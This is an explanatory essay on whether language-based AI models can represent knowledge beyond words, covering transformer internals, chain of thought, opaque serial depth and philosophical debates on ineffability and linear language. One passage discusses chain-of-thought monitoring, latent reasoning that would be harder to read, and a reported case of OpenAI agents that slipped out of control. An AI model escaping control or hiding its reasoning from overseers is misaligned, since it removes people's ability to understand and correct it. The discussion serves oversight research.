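# Thinking in words: can AI systems built on language represent what lies outside it?

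## How a language model works, and the argument that words limit it

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers (its weights). Its developers train it to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They learn mostly from text that people wrote, and they usually work through hard problems by writing out the steps in words. But people seem to know a good deal that they never put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright or how a clarinet sounds. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that a language model cannot represent this part of human knowledge, however large it grows. Whether they are right depends partly on which parts of the model's workings involve words.

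### One question, followed to its answer

Nearly all current models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A first step cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. The transformer works on these vectors. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

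These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a September 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the figure for the largest current models at around 100. Each layer adjusts the vector at every position in the text, and the vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. Layers make these adjustments using multi-layer perceptrons, which work on each position separately, and attention, which moves information between positions. For each token, attention computes how much weight to give to every earlier token and mixes in information from them in those proportions. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, warn against interpreting it as human attention and describe it as a form of smoothing, a weighted average whose weights adapt to the content.

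*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the earliest layers, the vector at each position holds little more than the identity of its token (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In later layers, the activity for "Dallas" sets off activity that stands for Texas, and the word "capital" sets off activity that favours naming a capital. The Texas and capital activity together raise the score for "Austin".

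The model predicts the next token from the last position, that of the word "is", so attention has to bring the relevant information there from the earlier words. The model multiplies the top-layer vector at that position by a fixed matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token.

"Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. To check that the model uses it as an intermediate step, Lindsey and colleagues interfered with the activations. When they suppressed the Dallas activity, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one. However, they traced the steps in a simplified stand-in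 for the model and got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on automating this kind of analysis, cites work that found two very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, so they are not unique to Claude.

### The loop through the token

Once the model has picked "Austin", it adds the token to the text and runs again over the longer text to get the next one. Everything between one token and the next is arithmetic on vectors. Write h(ℓ, t) for the activation at layer ℓ and position t. Each layer then computes

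h(ℓ, t) = F( h(ℓ−1, 1), h(ℓ−1, 2), …, h(ℓ−1, t) )

where F stands for that layer's attention and perceptron together. The formula permits one thing and rules out another. Position 50 can draw on the activations at positions 1 to 49, so the model does not forget its earlier computation when it writes a token. But every step goes one layer up. A result that first appears at layer 90 is of no use to layer 5 at any later position, because no route leads down.

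The top layer's results can return to the bottom layer only as the token the model picked. A choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, though not all of them necessarily hold useful information.

The limit matters for problems that take many steps in a row. The remedy is chain of thought, in which the model writes down its intermediate results and reads them back. Asked about Dallas in this way, it would first write that Dallas is in Texas, and the token "Texas" would then be available to the lowest layer for the remaining step. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the written steps as a working memory and distinguish two ways of getting them. Users first got them by prompting an ordinary model to think out loud, which improved its answers.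 Developers of the newer "reasoning models" train them to write long chains before answering. This training mostly rewards a correct final answer and does not grade the steps, so the steps take whatever form helps the model reach that answer.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the longest series of elementary operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform without passing through something readable. With L layers, vectors of D numbers and a text of T tokens, this depth grows in proportion to L × (log T + log D), so it depends mainly on the number of layers, and a longer text adds little. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with openly available weights, they put the depth at no more than 11,662 operations. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization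 of Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that writing more reasoning does not raise the figure, because the longest stretch without a token is still a single pass through the layers.

Two recent systems are partial exceptions to this rule. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly runs a query several times through a loop inside the model, although Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) describes the use as limited. Sheffield and colleagues quote the response of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google model that revises a whole block of tokens over repeated passes and carries vectors as well as tokens from one pass to the next. A model that fed only its own activations, and no words, back to itself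 would be doing what researchers call latent reasoning.

### Where language comes in

Language first enters the model as training data. During training, the model predicts what comes next in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The passages come from books, websites, manuals and conversations, but text also includes things other than language, such as computer code, chess games written in notation and the letter sequences biologists use for proteins.

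Language enters again in the output. The model's answer consists of tokens, and so does the chain of thought that leads up to it.

In *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate the "verbal space" of tokens, which people can read, from the "latent space" of activations, whose individual numbers have no straightforward meaning to a human reader. The model translates tokens into activations at the bottom of its stack of layers and translates activations back into tokens at the top. This doesn't settle whether the activations in between are words in another notation. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic asks what language, if any, Claude uses "in its head". The claim that a model "thinks in language" may therefore refer to its chain of thought or to its activations. It is plainly true of the chain of thought in most current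 reasoning models, but experiments are needed to establish whether it is true of the activations.

### Text-only and multimodal models

The phrase "trained on language alone" describes the models of 2020 better than today's. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all accept images. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a picture of a face and found that its middle layers registered what the picture showed. In a typical multimodal model, one component cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. These vectors join the sequence alongside those from words, and the same layers then process both.

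Most of the remaining text-only models have weights that anyone can download. Examples include Llama 3.1 8B, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and OpenAI's gpt-oss models (August 2025). In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1B version takes only text, while the 4B, 12B and 27B versions also take images.

Even a text-only model may have learned from something besides other people's sentences. When developers reward a model for programs that run or correct sums, the reward depends on a fact about the program or the sum. So the argument that words limit these systems applies in full only to some of them. For the rest, it has to be weakened, for example to the claim that text still makes up most of their training, or that they still reason in words about whatever they have learned from.

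### The argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from *AI and the limits of language*, an essay by Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun that Noema magazine published in August 2022. Browning is a philosopher, and LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. They wrote it after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had declared the company's chatbot LaMDA a person. They argued that the problem was less the AI than "the limited nature of language", and concluded that such systems were "doomed to a shallow understanding". In their view, people expected more because of an old assumption in philosophy and science that knowing something means thinking the right sentence.

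Others have made the same case. The Hedgehog Review (2023) argues that no language model, however large, could capture some ways of knowing, including tacit, embodied and musical knowledge. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026) challenges the commercial bet that AI could become superhuman simply by learning patterns in language at sufficient scale, while accepting that language is a singular tool for human thinking.

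Put together from its various versions, the argument runs as follows.

1. Language is a linear string of symbols, and the needs of communication within groups have shaped it.
2. It therefore leaves out part of what people know and think.
3. A system trained on language receives only what language carries.
4. Such a system also reasons in language.
5. So it cannot represent what language leaves out.

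The first step of the argument joins two claims, one about the form of language and one about its purpose, and either could be true without the other. The claim about purpose has support from the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues, who hold, as Lupyan and colleagues summarise them, that language serves strictly to communicate and that thought does not depend on it. The second step does not follow from the first alone, because a string of symbols made for communication might still be able to convey anything a person knows. It also needs examples of knowledge that language fails to convey.

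Critics dispute the third premise from opposite directions. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, would make it stricter. They reject the assumptions that a language is a complete thing for a model to capture and that a body of text captures it, so on their account a model gets less than language carries. Lupyan and colleagues think a model gets more than the premise suggests. They argue that vocabularies contain abstractions that many generations worked out, and that a system that has to predict text well enough learns grammar and also much of the structure of the world that produced the text, including perceptual relationships and causal links. If they are right, a model can come to represent things that its training text never states, much as a detective who has only witness statements may work out something that no witness said.

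The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise. The first three concern what information the model receives, and on their own they allow for a model that infers information it was never given. The fourth rules this out by adding that the model can hold what it infers only in words. It would also extend the argument to multimodal models, since a system that sees a picture but reasons about it only in words would lose whatever words could not express. Without the fourth premise, a defender of the conclusion has to show that the missing knowledge leaves no trace in text from which a model could recover it.

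The fourth premise also bears on whether people can oversee these systems. Korbak and colleagues hold that for hard enough tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. According to Infobae, chain-of-thought records were decisive in helping investigators understand why OpenAI agents that had slipped out of control acted as they did. *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes the same written steps as a bottleneck, where the model must compress a vector of thousands of numbers into letters and then unpack it again. Both descriptions can be accurate. If the fourth premise is true, a language model's reasoning goes no further than its words, so the model is limited but readable. If the premise is false, the model may be less limited than the argument implies, and harder to read.

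The argument that words limit a model could also be partly true. A standard transformer uses words to get from one pass to the next, but not for the work within a pass, so it might reason in language over long stretches and in some other form over short ones. How much it could represent, and how much of that a reader would see in its text, would then depend on what it can compute in the hundred or so layers of a single pass.

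## What it can mean for something to lie outside language

The second premise of the argument is that language leaves out part of what people know and think. Its defenders point to things like the smell of coffee, the colour red or the ability to ride a bicycle. But these are left out for different reasons, and whatever stops a cyclist from explaining how she balances may not stop a language model from learning about it. "Outside language" can mean at least five things.

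### Five senses

Some things lie outside language only because nobody has described them. The order of the books on a particular shelf may never have appeared in any text, but anyone looking at the shelf could write it down in a few minutes.

A person may also know something without being able to state it. English speakers hear at once that "a red big car" sounds wrong, but few can give the rule. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky credit speakers with tacit knowledge of such rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) points out, these linguists often state the rules using concepts that ordinary speakers do not have.

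In other cases, the difficulty comes from the listener. In *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023) imagine Alice trying to tell Bob, who has been blind from birth, what it is like to see red. She would manage much better with a sighted listener.

Length can also be an obstacle to putting something into words. Someone could in principle describe a photograph of an oak down to the position and colour of every leaf, but the description would be so long that nobody would write or read it.

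Finally, something might be strictly ineffable, meaning that no speaker could express it to any listener. The aroma of coffee is a popular candidate. Levinson and Majid (2014), in *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, use the word more loosely, for how hard a percept or concept is to put into words. They argue that comparing the senses in this respect could show how language interacts with the rest of the mind.

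### The aroma of coffee

The coffee example comes from section 610 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, where he writes, "Describe the aroma of coffee—why can't it be done?" and then asks whether we lack the words. Mounce (1989) quotes the section in *The Aroma of Coffee*. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) open *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* with these questions and suggest that the aroma might be fully inarticulable.

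But Wittgenstein also asks what the words are lacking *for*, where we got the idea that such a description must be possible, and whether we have ever felt the lack of one, or tried to give one and failed. One reading of these questions is that a description succeeds or fails at a particular job. "Roasted, bitter, a little burnt" is enough to tell coffee from mint tea, at least for someone who knows how roasted and burnt things smell. It fails if the job is to make the listener smell coffee, just as a description of a table fails to produce a table.

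A good description of a table would let someone who had never seen it pick it out in a furniture shop, but someone who had never smelled anything like coffee probably could not pick out its aroma from words alone. Coffee drinkers, however, discuss the aroma with each other without much difficulty. So the coffee example is better evidence that some listeners lack the experience a description relies on than that the aroma is ineffable.

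### Does experience outrun concepts?

Philosophers have debated a related claim, that people's experience represents more than they have concepts for. A concept here is a component of a thought. To believe that the car is in the driveway, for example, one needs the concepts of a car and a driveway. Gareth Evans introduced the notion of nonconceptual content in 1982, for mental states that represent the world in ways their owner lacks the concepts to specify. The best-known argument for such content, which Christopher Peacocke developed from Evans's remarks, is based on how fine-grained perception is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument roughly like this.

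1. A person can see the difference between two very similar colour chips, red27 and red29, so her experience represents them as different.
2. An accurate account of what her experience represents must therefore distinguish the two shades.
3. She has no concept of red27 or of red29, and simply judges both chips to be red.
4. So her experience represents something for which she has no concept.

Evans supported the claim about missing concepts by asking, rhetorically, whether we even understand the proposal that people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart.

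John McDowell replied that they do. Someone looking at the chip can think "that shade", and McDowell counts this as a concept as specific as the experience. *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content* (Bermúdez and Cahen, 2024) records that he changed the wording to "coloured thus" after Peacocke and others objected that "that shade" brings in a general concept. On his view, a person who sees the chip and concludes that it is red has moved from a precise concept to a vaguer one.

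McDowell's critics replied that if "coloured thus" expresses a real concept, the person must be able to use it in thinking even after the chip is gone. Sean Kelly calls this the re-identification condition. McDowell himself describes the concept as a capacity to recognise the shade. But people can see finer differences than they can remember. Someone who sees red27 and is shown a chip a moment after it is taken away may be unable to say whether the chip is red27 or red29, though she could tell the two apart side by side. Diana Raffman has discussed the experimental support for this gap. If the critics are right, the person saw red27 in full detail without ever having a concept of it.

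McDowell's defenders have tried to weaken the condition. Bill Brewer revised it, and Philippe Chuard considered several versions and argued that having a concept requires none of them. Textor (2009) argues that a person can reason correctly from a judgement about "that shade" even if she couldn't recognise the shade again, because she is entitled to rely on her memory to keep track of which shade she first picked out. Kelly, among others, still holds that re-identification is essential. The dispute is partly about what should count as a concept, so better experiments on memory would not end it.

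Richard Heck and Joseph Levine raise another objection, which does not depend on memory. They argue that a person has to see a colour before she can single it out in thought as "that colour", so singling it out cannot be what gives the seeing its content. Brewer answers that having the experience just *is* entertaining a content that includes the concept "that colour", so seeing the colour does not cause the thought. This answer is consistent, but it comes close to restating the view that Heck and Levine are attacking.

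Annalisa Coliva and José Luis Bermúdez have both pointed out that even if people had a concept for every shade they can see, it would not follow that they need those concepts to see. Peacocke now relies mostly on the case of animals and infants, who presumably see a brown tree in green grass much as adults do but lack the concepts to say so. I find this argument more persuasive because it does not depend on how long a concept must last.

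The debate settles less about language models than it seems to, because it concerns the perceiver's concepts, and a person can lack a concept that her language has a word for. A colour scientist, for example, could use the word "red27" for a shade that the perceiver has no concept of. McDowell's reply has the opposite limitation. "That shade" is precise for someone who can look at the chip, but someone who reads "she painted the hall that shade" can't tell which shade it was. So McDowell could be right about perception, and text could still leave the shade out.

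### A colour in six characters

Text does not have to rely on pointing, however. English has eleven basic colour words, by the usual count. Suppose that people can tell apart two million shades. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one item out of N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits:

- eleven colour words: log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits
- two million shades: log₂ 2,000,000 ≈ 21 bits

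Each basic colour word therefore covers about 180,000 shades on average, so identifying a particular shade takes about 17.5 more bits of information than the word provides.

The figure of two million is rough. In *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, Papineau (2015) says that nearly all philosophers assume people have well over a million different visual responses to coloured surfaces, but he doubts it. The calculation is not very sensitive to the number, though, because halving it removes just one bit. Even 10,000 shades would take about 13 bits, almost ten more than the colour words provide.

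Web designers solved this problem long ago with six-digit hexadecimal codes. Each digit is one of sixteen characters (0 to 9 and A to F), and each pair of digits gives the amount of red, green or blue on a scale from 0 to 255. The code 8B4513, for example, means 139 parts red, 69 green and 19 blue, which makes a dark brown. Each code is 24 bits long, so there are 16⁶, or about 16.8 million, of them, more than enough for two million shades. Screens cannot show every colour people can see, but a wider scale would need only a few more digits.

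A six-character code can identify any shade completely, but reading "8B4513" doesn't enable someone to pick that brown out of a row of similar ones. Even a person blind from birth can work out from the code that the colour has much more red in it than blue, and can calculate which of two other codes is closer to it. To recognise the shade, a sighted reader would have to type the code into a computer and look at the colour on the screen.

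### Any recording can become text

The same method works for much more than single colours, which raises an objection to the idea that anything could lie beyond words. Any digital picture or sound recording is a finite string of bits, and anyone can write out those bits in letters and digits, so text can carry whatever the picture or recording contains. A photograph of a million pixels, at six characters per pixel, takes six million characters, or about 3,000 pages. One second of a clarinet, recorded in a single channel at CD quality, takes 176,400 hexadecimal digits.

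If this encoding objection is right, people who say that something "cannot be expressed in words" cannot mean that no string of characters would hold it. They must mean that the reader cannot use the string, that producing or using it would take more effort than anyone would make, or that the file never contained the experience they are talking about.

The best reply is that six million characters of pixel values are text but not language. Speakers of a language share the meanings of its words and can understand a sentence as they hear it. Nobody understands the photograph this way, because a program has to turn the characters back into a picture and a screen has to show it to someone. The defender of the second premise can therefore accept everything in the objection and answer that the premise was about language rather than text.

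I think this reply works for conversation between people. It is less convincing when the listener is a language model, because not all of a model's training text is language. A string that is useless to a human reader might be useful to a model, and only experiments can show whether it is. The objection also has a practical weakness, because people could publish their photographs as digits but mostly don't, so the text used to train models contains few photographs.

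### Ineffability as lost information

Ji and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, have tried to make the notion of ineffability exact. They start from entropy, H(X), the average number of bits it takes to specify which state X is in, and use it to measure how rich an experience is. If Y is a report of X, then the ineffability of X is the information that Y fails to convey:

H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

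Here I(X;Y) is the information that X and Y share. If X is one of two million equally likely shades, about 17.5 bits are lost when Y is a basic colour word, and none when Y is an exact code for the shade. Ineffability on this definition is a matter of degree and always relative to a particular report.

They also use Kolmogorov complexity, because entropy ignores what a state is about. If Bob thinks of Beethoven whenever Alice thinks of tennis, his thoughts predict hers perfectly and H(X|Y) is low, even though she has conveyed nothing about tennis. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem. It is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given state, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x given y.

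In the brain, patterns of activity tend to settle into a limited number of stable states, called attractors. Many different paths end in the same attractor, so the path cannot be recovered from the attractor alone. Ji and colleagues propose that working memory behaves like this and passes only its settled states on to speech. Putting a state into words loses more information. A message of n characters, from an alphabet of 256, carries at most 8n bits, while the state of a brain depends on the activity of up to about 100 billion neurons. The sentence "I saw a fat cat", for example, leaves out the cat's colour, its pose and the room it was in.

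This would also explain why people notice that something is missing. In George Sperling's 1960 experiments, people briefly saw a grid of letters. They could report any one row if he asked for it immediately, but not the other rows afterwards, yet they insisted they had seen more. Ji and colleagues suggest that the settled state holds the letters of the requested row, a summary of the whole grid and an estimate of how much the summary left out. A person could then report that her experience was richer than her description without being able to report the rest.

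When there is a listener, the listener's brain matters as well. Write *s* for Alice's experience and *m* for her message. On average over the experiences that could lie behind the message,

K(s | m, Bob) ≤ H(S | m) + K(Alice | Bob) + c

The left side is how much more information Bob needs to reconstruct Alice's experience. H(S | m) is what her message leaves open even for someone who knows exactly how her brain works, K(Alice | Bob) measures how far her brain's workings differ from his, and c is a constant. The more their brains differ, the more Bob may be missing. The formula sets only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a very different listener must miss a lot. It does imply that if Bob misses far more than the message leaves open, their brains must differ a good deal.

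Ji and colleagues discuss Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has learned everything about colour vision inside a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something new, and Jackson concluded that what she learns must be a non-physical fact. Ji and colleagues reply that knowing how a brain responds to red does not make Mary's own brain respond that way. In their view, what she gains is closest to an ability.

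The argument rests on the large assumptions that brain activity fully determines experience, that working memory runs on attractors, and that a computer could write down a brain state with finite precision. Since some program can print any finite string, the last assumption leads to the conclusion that experiences are "describable in principle", even to a listener who knows nothing. The way the problem is set up therefore rules out strict ineffability. Someone who shares Jackson's original view would reject the first assumption and wouldn't be persuaded by the rest.

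The account also doesn't explain why brain states feel like anything at all, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that it may not settle every question about the gap between physical processes and experience. It doesn't distinguish information that matters to the experience from information that doesn't, either. Much of the activity of 100 billion neurons may have nothing to do with seeing a cat, so comparing it with the length of a sentence probably exaggerates how much of the experience is lost.

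### What this means for the second premise

Language could describe things that nobody has described yet, so they do not support the premise that something lies outside it. They do limit a model in practice, because its training text won't contain descriptions of them and it would have to infer them.

Knowledge that a person cannot state does little by itself to support the premise. Someone else may be able to state it, as linguists do with rules of grammar. And people who cannot state a rule still produce sentences that follow it, so a system that reads enough of those sentences has something to learn from.

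Language, or at least text, could give the position of every leaf on the oak, but people leave it out because the description would be too long. This supports a weaker version of the premise, that the text people actually write omits a great deal of visual detail, whether or not language has to omit it.

If something were strictly ineffable, the premise would be true as stated, but it is hard to find a convincing case. The smell of coffee and the colour red don't qualify, because people who have experienced them can tell each other something about them. To show that something is strictly ineffable, one would have to show that no possible listener could understand a description of it, including listeners very unlike us.

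The premise is strongest when the listener lacks the experience. A text-only model is in something like Bob's position with every colour, smell and sound. But what words convey then depends on the particular listener, so we cannot determine the limit from language alone. Spangher and colleagues have begun to measure this limit between models. In their experiments, one model labels texts by some concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees only the texts and labels, and writes the instruction it infers was used to produce the labels. The researchers then compare the labels that the two instructions produce on new texts, and use the trend across models of different sizes to predict how well stronger models could do.

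They tried about 1,200 concepts. Models could already pass on those that depend on local patterns, like the surprise ending, and stronger models might manage those that depend on a whole text, like the coherence of a story's invented world. Models seemed to reach a limit with concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as "comic voice". Yet people showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled with. This suggests that some of what looks like a limit of language is a limit of the particular reader. It doesn't prove that people could explain "comic voice" to each other in words, because they might agree as a result of shared experiences.

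## Is language linear, and does that limit it?

The argument that words limit a model starts from the idea that language is linear. This can mean that words come one after another, that speakers have to put what they know in some order before they can say it, or that meaning itself is linear. The first two claims are true. But most linguists would deny the third, and without something like it, it is hard to show that the form of language limits what it can express.

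### Order in speech and order in meaning

In *Course in General Linguistics*, published posthumously in 1916, the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure gave the linguistic sign two basic characteristics. The bond between a word's sound and its meaning is arbitrary, since nothing about the idea of a sister requires the sounds of the French word *sœur*. The sound is also linear, because it unfolds in time, which has only one dimension. Saussure made this second claim about the signifier, his term for the sound side of the sign, and not about the sign's meaning.

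The claim is only roughly true even for sound. A rising pitch can turn "you're leaving" into a question while the words stay the same. Sign languages are much less linear, because a signer can use both hands, the face and the upper body at once. In American Sign Language, a headshake can negate a sentence while the hands sign it. A signer can also use one hand to represent a car and the other a person, and position them in front of her to show where the car stopped in relation to the person. Signs still follow one another, but strict linearity is more a feature of speech and writing than of language in general.

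In *The speaker's linearization problem*, the Dutch psycholinguist Willem Levelt (1981) explains that speakers largely cannot express several propositions at once, so they have to find an order for what they want to convey. They can usually describe events in the order in which they happened, but an apartment has no such order. According to Levelt (1993), people describe an apartment by taking an imaginary tour, either walking through the rooms or moving their gaze across them.

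What the listener learns need not keep the order of the tour. Levelt (1982) counts a description of a spatial pattern as complete if a listener who knows that kind of pattern can draw it from the description. Tversky (1991) cites a good deal of research showing that readers represent both the wording of a text and the situation it describes. A driver who has memorised directions and meets a "No Left Turn" sign can find another way round if she has built a mental map from them, but would be stuck with only the list of turns.

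Descriptions can still lose something. In an example from Levelt (1996), a ball lies at a chair's left side, and a speaker can describe its position using the chair's own left, her own left or right, or compass directions. The scene does not determine which system she uses, and a listener who doesn't know which one she chose may misjudge where the ball is. But another sentence can clear up the ambiguity.

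Even within a single sentence, meaning depends on more than the order of the words. "Old men and women" has two readings, depending on whether "old" goes with "men" or with "men and women". In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet". Grammarians explain both facts by grouping words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, so that words far apart in the sentence can be close together in its structure. Stefan Frank, Rens Bod and Morten Christiansen argued in *How Hierarchical Is Language Use?* (2012) that people rely on sequential patterns far more than this account suggests. That dispute is about how people process sentences, and on either view a sentence can describe a situation that has no linear order.

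### Sentences and pictures

The American philosopher Susanne Langer thought that word order limits what language can express. In *Philosophy in a New Key* (1942), she compared speech to a clothesline, where clothes that are worn one over another have to hang side by side. She called symbols of this kind discursive, and held that only thoughts that can be arranged this way can be spoken. She called pictures presentational symbols. Their parts are seen all at once and have no fixed meanings. A patch of shade might be part of a nose in one photograph and part of a door in another, so nobody could write a dictionary of patches or translate one picture into another piece by piece.

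Langer combined two differences here, and the one about simultaneity is weaker than it looks. People scan a large painting bit by bit, and a reader can hold a whole paragraph in mind or turn back a page. The lack of a vocabulary seems more important. It explains why a description of a face can list every feature and still fail to convey the likeness, which depends on small differences in shape that we have no words for.

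Browning and LeCun reach a similar position by arguing that every scheme for representing things compresses information and so loses some of it. They think language conveys discrete objects, their properties and their relations well, at a high level of abstraction, but does badly with irregular shapes, the motion of objects or the brushwork of a painting, which images and recordings convey easily. They point out that IKEA manages without written instructions and that visitors find their way around New York by following coloured lines on a map. They also acknowledge that pictures have limits, and ask what a picture of "Either Picasso or Twombly" would look like.

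Information can be hard for a given scheme to represent, or impossible, and these are very different problems. Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon distinguished them in *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other. A diagram and a set of sentences can hold the same information and still differ greatly in how much work they leave to the reader.

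### Ten objects in a room

A room with ten objects has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of objects, so describing where each object is relative to every other would take 45 sentences. A floor plan specifies all of these relations with 20 numbers, two coordinates for each object. With a hundred objects, there are 4,950 relations and 200 coordinates.

This looks like a serious weakness of language, but a writer can give coordinates too. "The lamp is 1 metre from the west wall and 1 metre from the south wall" is an ordinary sentence, and ten such sentences locate everything in the room. If the desk is 4 metres from the west wall and 5 metres from the south wall, its distance from the lamp is

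√((4 − 1)² + (5 − 1)²) = 5 metres.

The ten sentences and the plan are therefore informationally equivalent, at least up to the precision of the measurements, but far from computationally equivalent. A person with the plan can find the object nearest the lamp by looking, while a person with only the sentences has to calculate nine distances and compare them. Finding the two objects closest together from the sentences takes all 45 distances. Larkin and Simon explained such differences partly by how much searching each format requires. A diagram stores information by location, so facts that a reader needs together tend to be near each other, whereas in a list they may be anywhere.

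Suppose instead that the sentences give only the order from left to right. The lamp is left of the desk, the desk is left of the bed, and so on through the ten objects. Nine sentences determine all 45 left-right relations but state only nine, so the reader has to infer the other 36. To learn that the lamp is left of the tenth object, she has to link all nine sentences. If she draws the objects in the stated order, she can see the other 36 relations without inferring them. Atsushi Shimojima, a logician who studies diagrams, used the term "free ride" for cases like this, where drawing some facts also shows others that follow from them.

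The plan is also easier to keep up to date. Moving the lamp across the room changes one mark on the plan but can make up to nine of the 45 sentences false. A list of sentences can also contradict itself, for example by putting the lamp left of the desk, the desk left of the bed and the bed left of the lamp, an arrangement that nobody can draw on an ordinary plan.

### What a map cannot easily say

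The same rigidity makes some simple statements hard to draw. "The lamp is beside the desk" doesn't specify which side the lamp is on, but anyone who draws it has to choose one. The drawing has to include details that the original information left open, a problem Shimojima also studied under the name "over-specificity".

It is therefore hard to show "or" on a map. If the key is in the desk or under the bed, showing both possibilities takes two plans. Ten independent uncertainties of this kind give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements, which ten short sentences can describe.

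"Not" is also hard to show on a plan. An empty corner might mean that nothing stands there or that nobody looked. Mapmakers can agree that a blank means nothing is there, but then they can't leave a corner undecided. As for "every", a plan of a hotel might show a lamp in each room, but not whether a rule would require one in a new room too. "Every room has a lamp" also describes the hotel without specifying how many rooms there are, which no plan can do.

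Elisabeth Camp, in *Thinking with Maps* (2007), argued that maps are a real alternative to sentences as a medium of thought. A map has parts with fixed meanings that a mapmaker can recombine. For example, the symbol for a church can go next to any road. A creature that thought in maps could therefore have many systematically related thoughts without anything like a sentence in its head. Camp accepted that some thoughts, especially general ones, would be hard or impossible for such a creature. Special symbols, such as a crossed-out lamp for "no lamp here", can let maps express more, but the more a map depends on them, the less of its meaning comes from the layout.

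The comparison supports the argument's second premise, that language leaves out part of what people know, less than it first seems to. Sentences can record all the information a plan contains about the objects in a room, but they are harder to use. How much that matters depends on how well the reader can search and calculate. A model that can quickly rebuild the plan from the sentences would lose very little.

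### A line of words and a stack of vectors

A language model writes one token at a time, so it too faces Levelt's linearization problem. When it reads, however, attention draws on all the earlier tokens at once, so the model needs separate information about their order. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard design, in which the model adds a second vector to each token's vector to mark its place in the text.

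The model's computation on the text doesn't have to be linear either. An activation with thousands of numbers can easily hold the 20 coordinates of the objects in the room, and the layers could calculate with them directly. This doesn't show that models build such plans, only that linear output doesn't imply linear representation. Browning and LeCun don't make that inference. They list the distributed knowledge in trained neural networks among the nonlinguistic ways of representing things, and describe what a language model learns as a kind of know-how. They object that text contains too little of the right information for the model to learn from.

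One of the problems that Feng and colleagues study shows how a line of symbols can carry a structure with two dimensions. The edit distance between two words is the smallest number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The usual method fills in a grid, in which the cell D(j, k) holds the distance between the first j letters of one word and the first k letters of the other:

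D(j, k) = min( D(j, k−1) + 1, D(j−1, k) + 1, D(j−1, k−1) + c )

Here c is 0 if the two letters match and 1 if they don't. Each cell depends on its neighbours to the left, above and diagonally. For "cat" and "cart" the grid has 4 rows and 5 columns. If a model writes the cells out row by row, the neighbour above a cell is five entries back in the text. Attention can fetch that entry, so the model can use a line of text as a grid. Feng and colleagues trained small transformers to write out such grids for strings of about 12 to 20 characters, and three layers were enough for almost perfect accuracy.

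### What written steps add

Browning and LeCun noted in 2022 that a model could explain long division without being able to do it, and took this as a sign that talking about a skill is different from having it. But long division is an unusual skill because people do it largely by writing down steps. Skills like this consist mostly of producing the right sequence of symbols. Several theorems now describe what a transformer gains by producing such a sequence.

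A game with cups illustrates how writing down intermediate steps can help a transformer. Five cups stand in a row, someone swaps two of them at a time, and the player has to name the final arrangement after n swaps. The effect of each swap depends on the arrangement before it. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can combine many swaps in parallel, but it seems to run out of layers when n is large enough. If it writes down the arrangement after every swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

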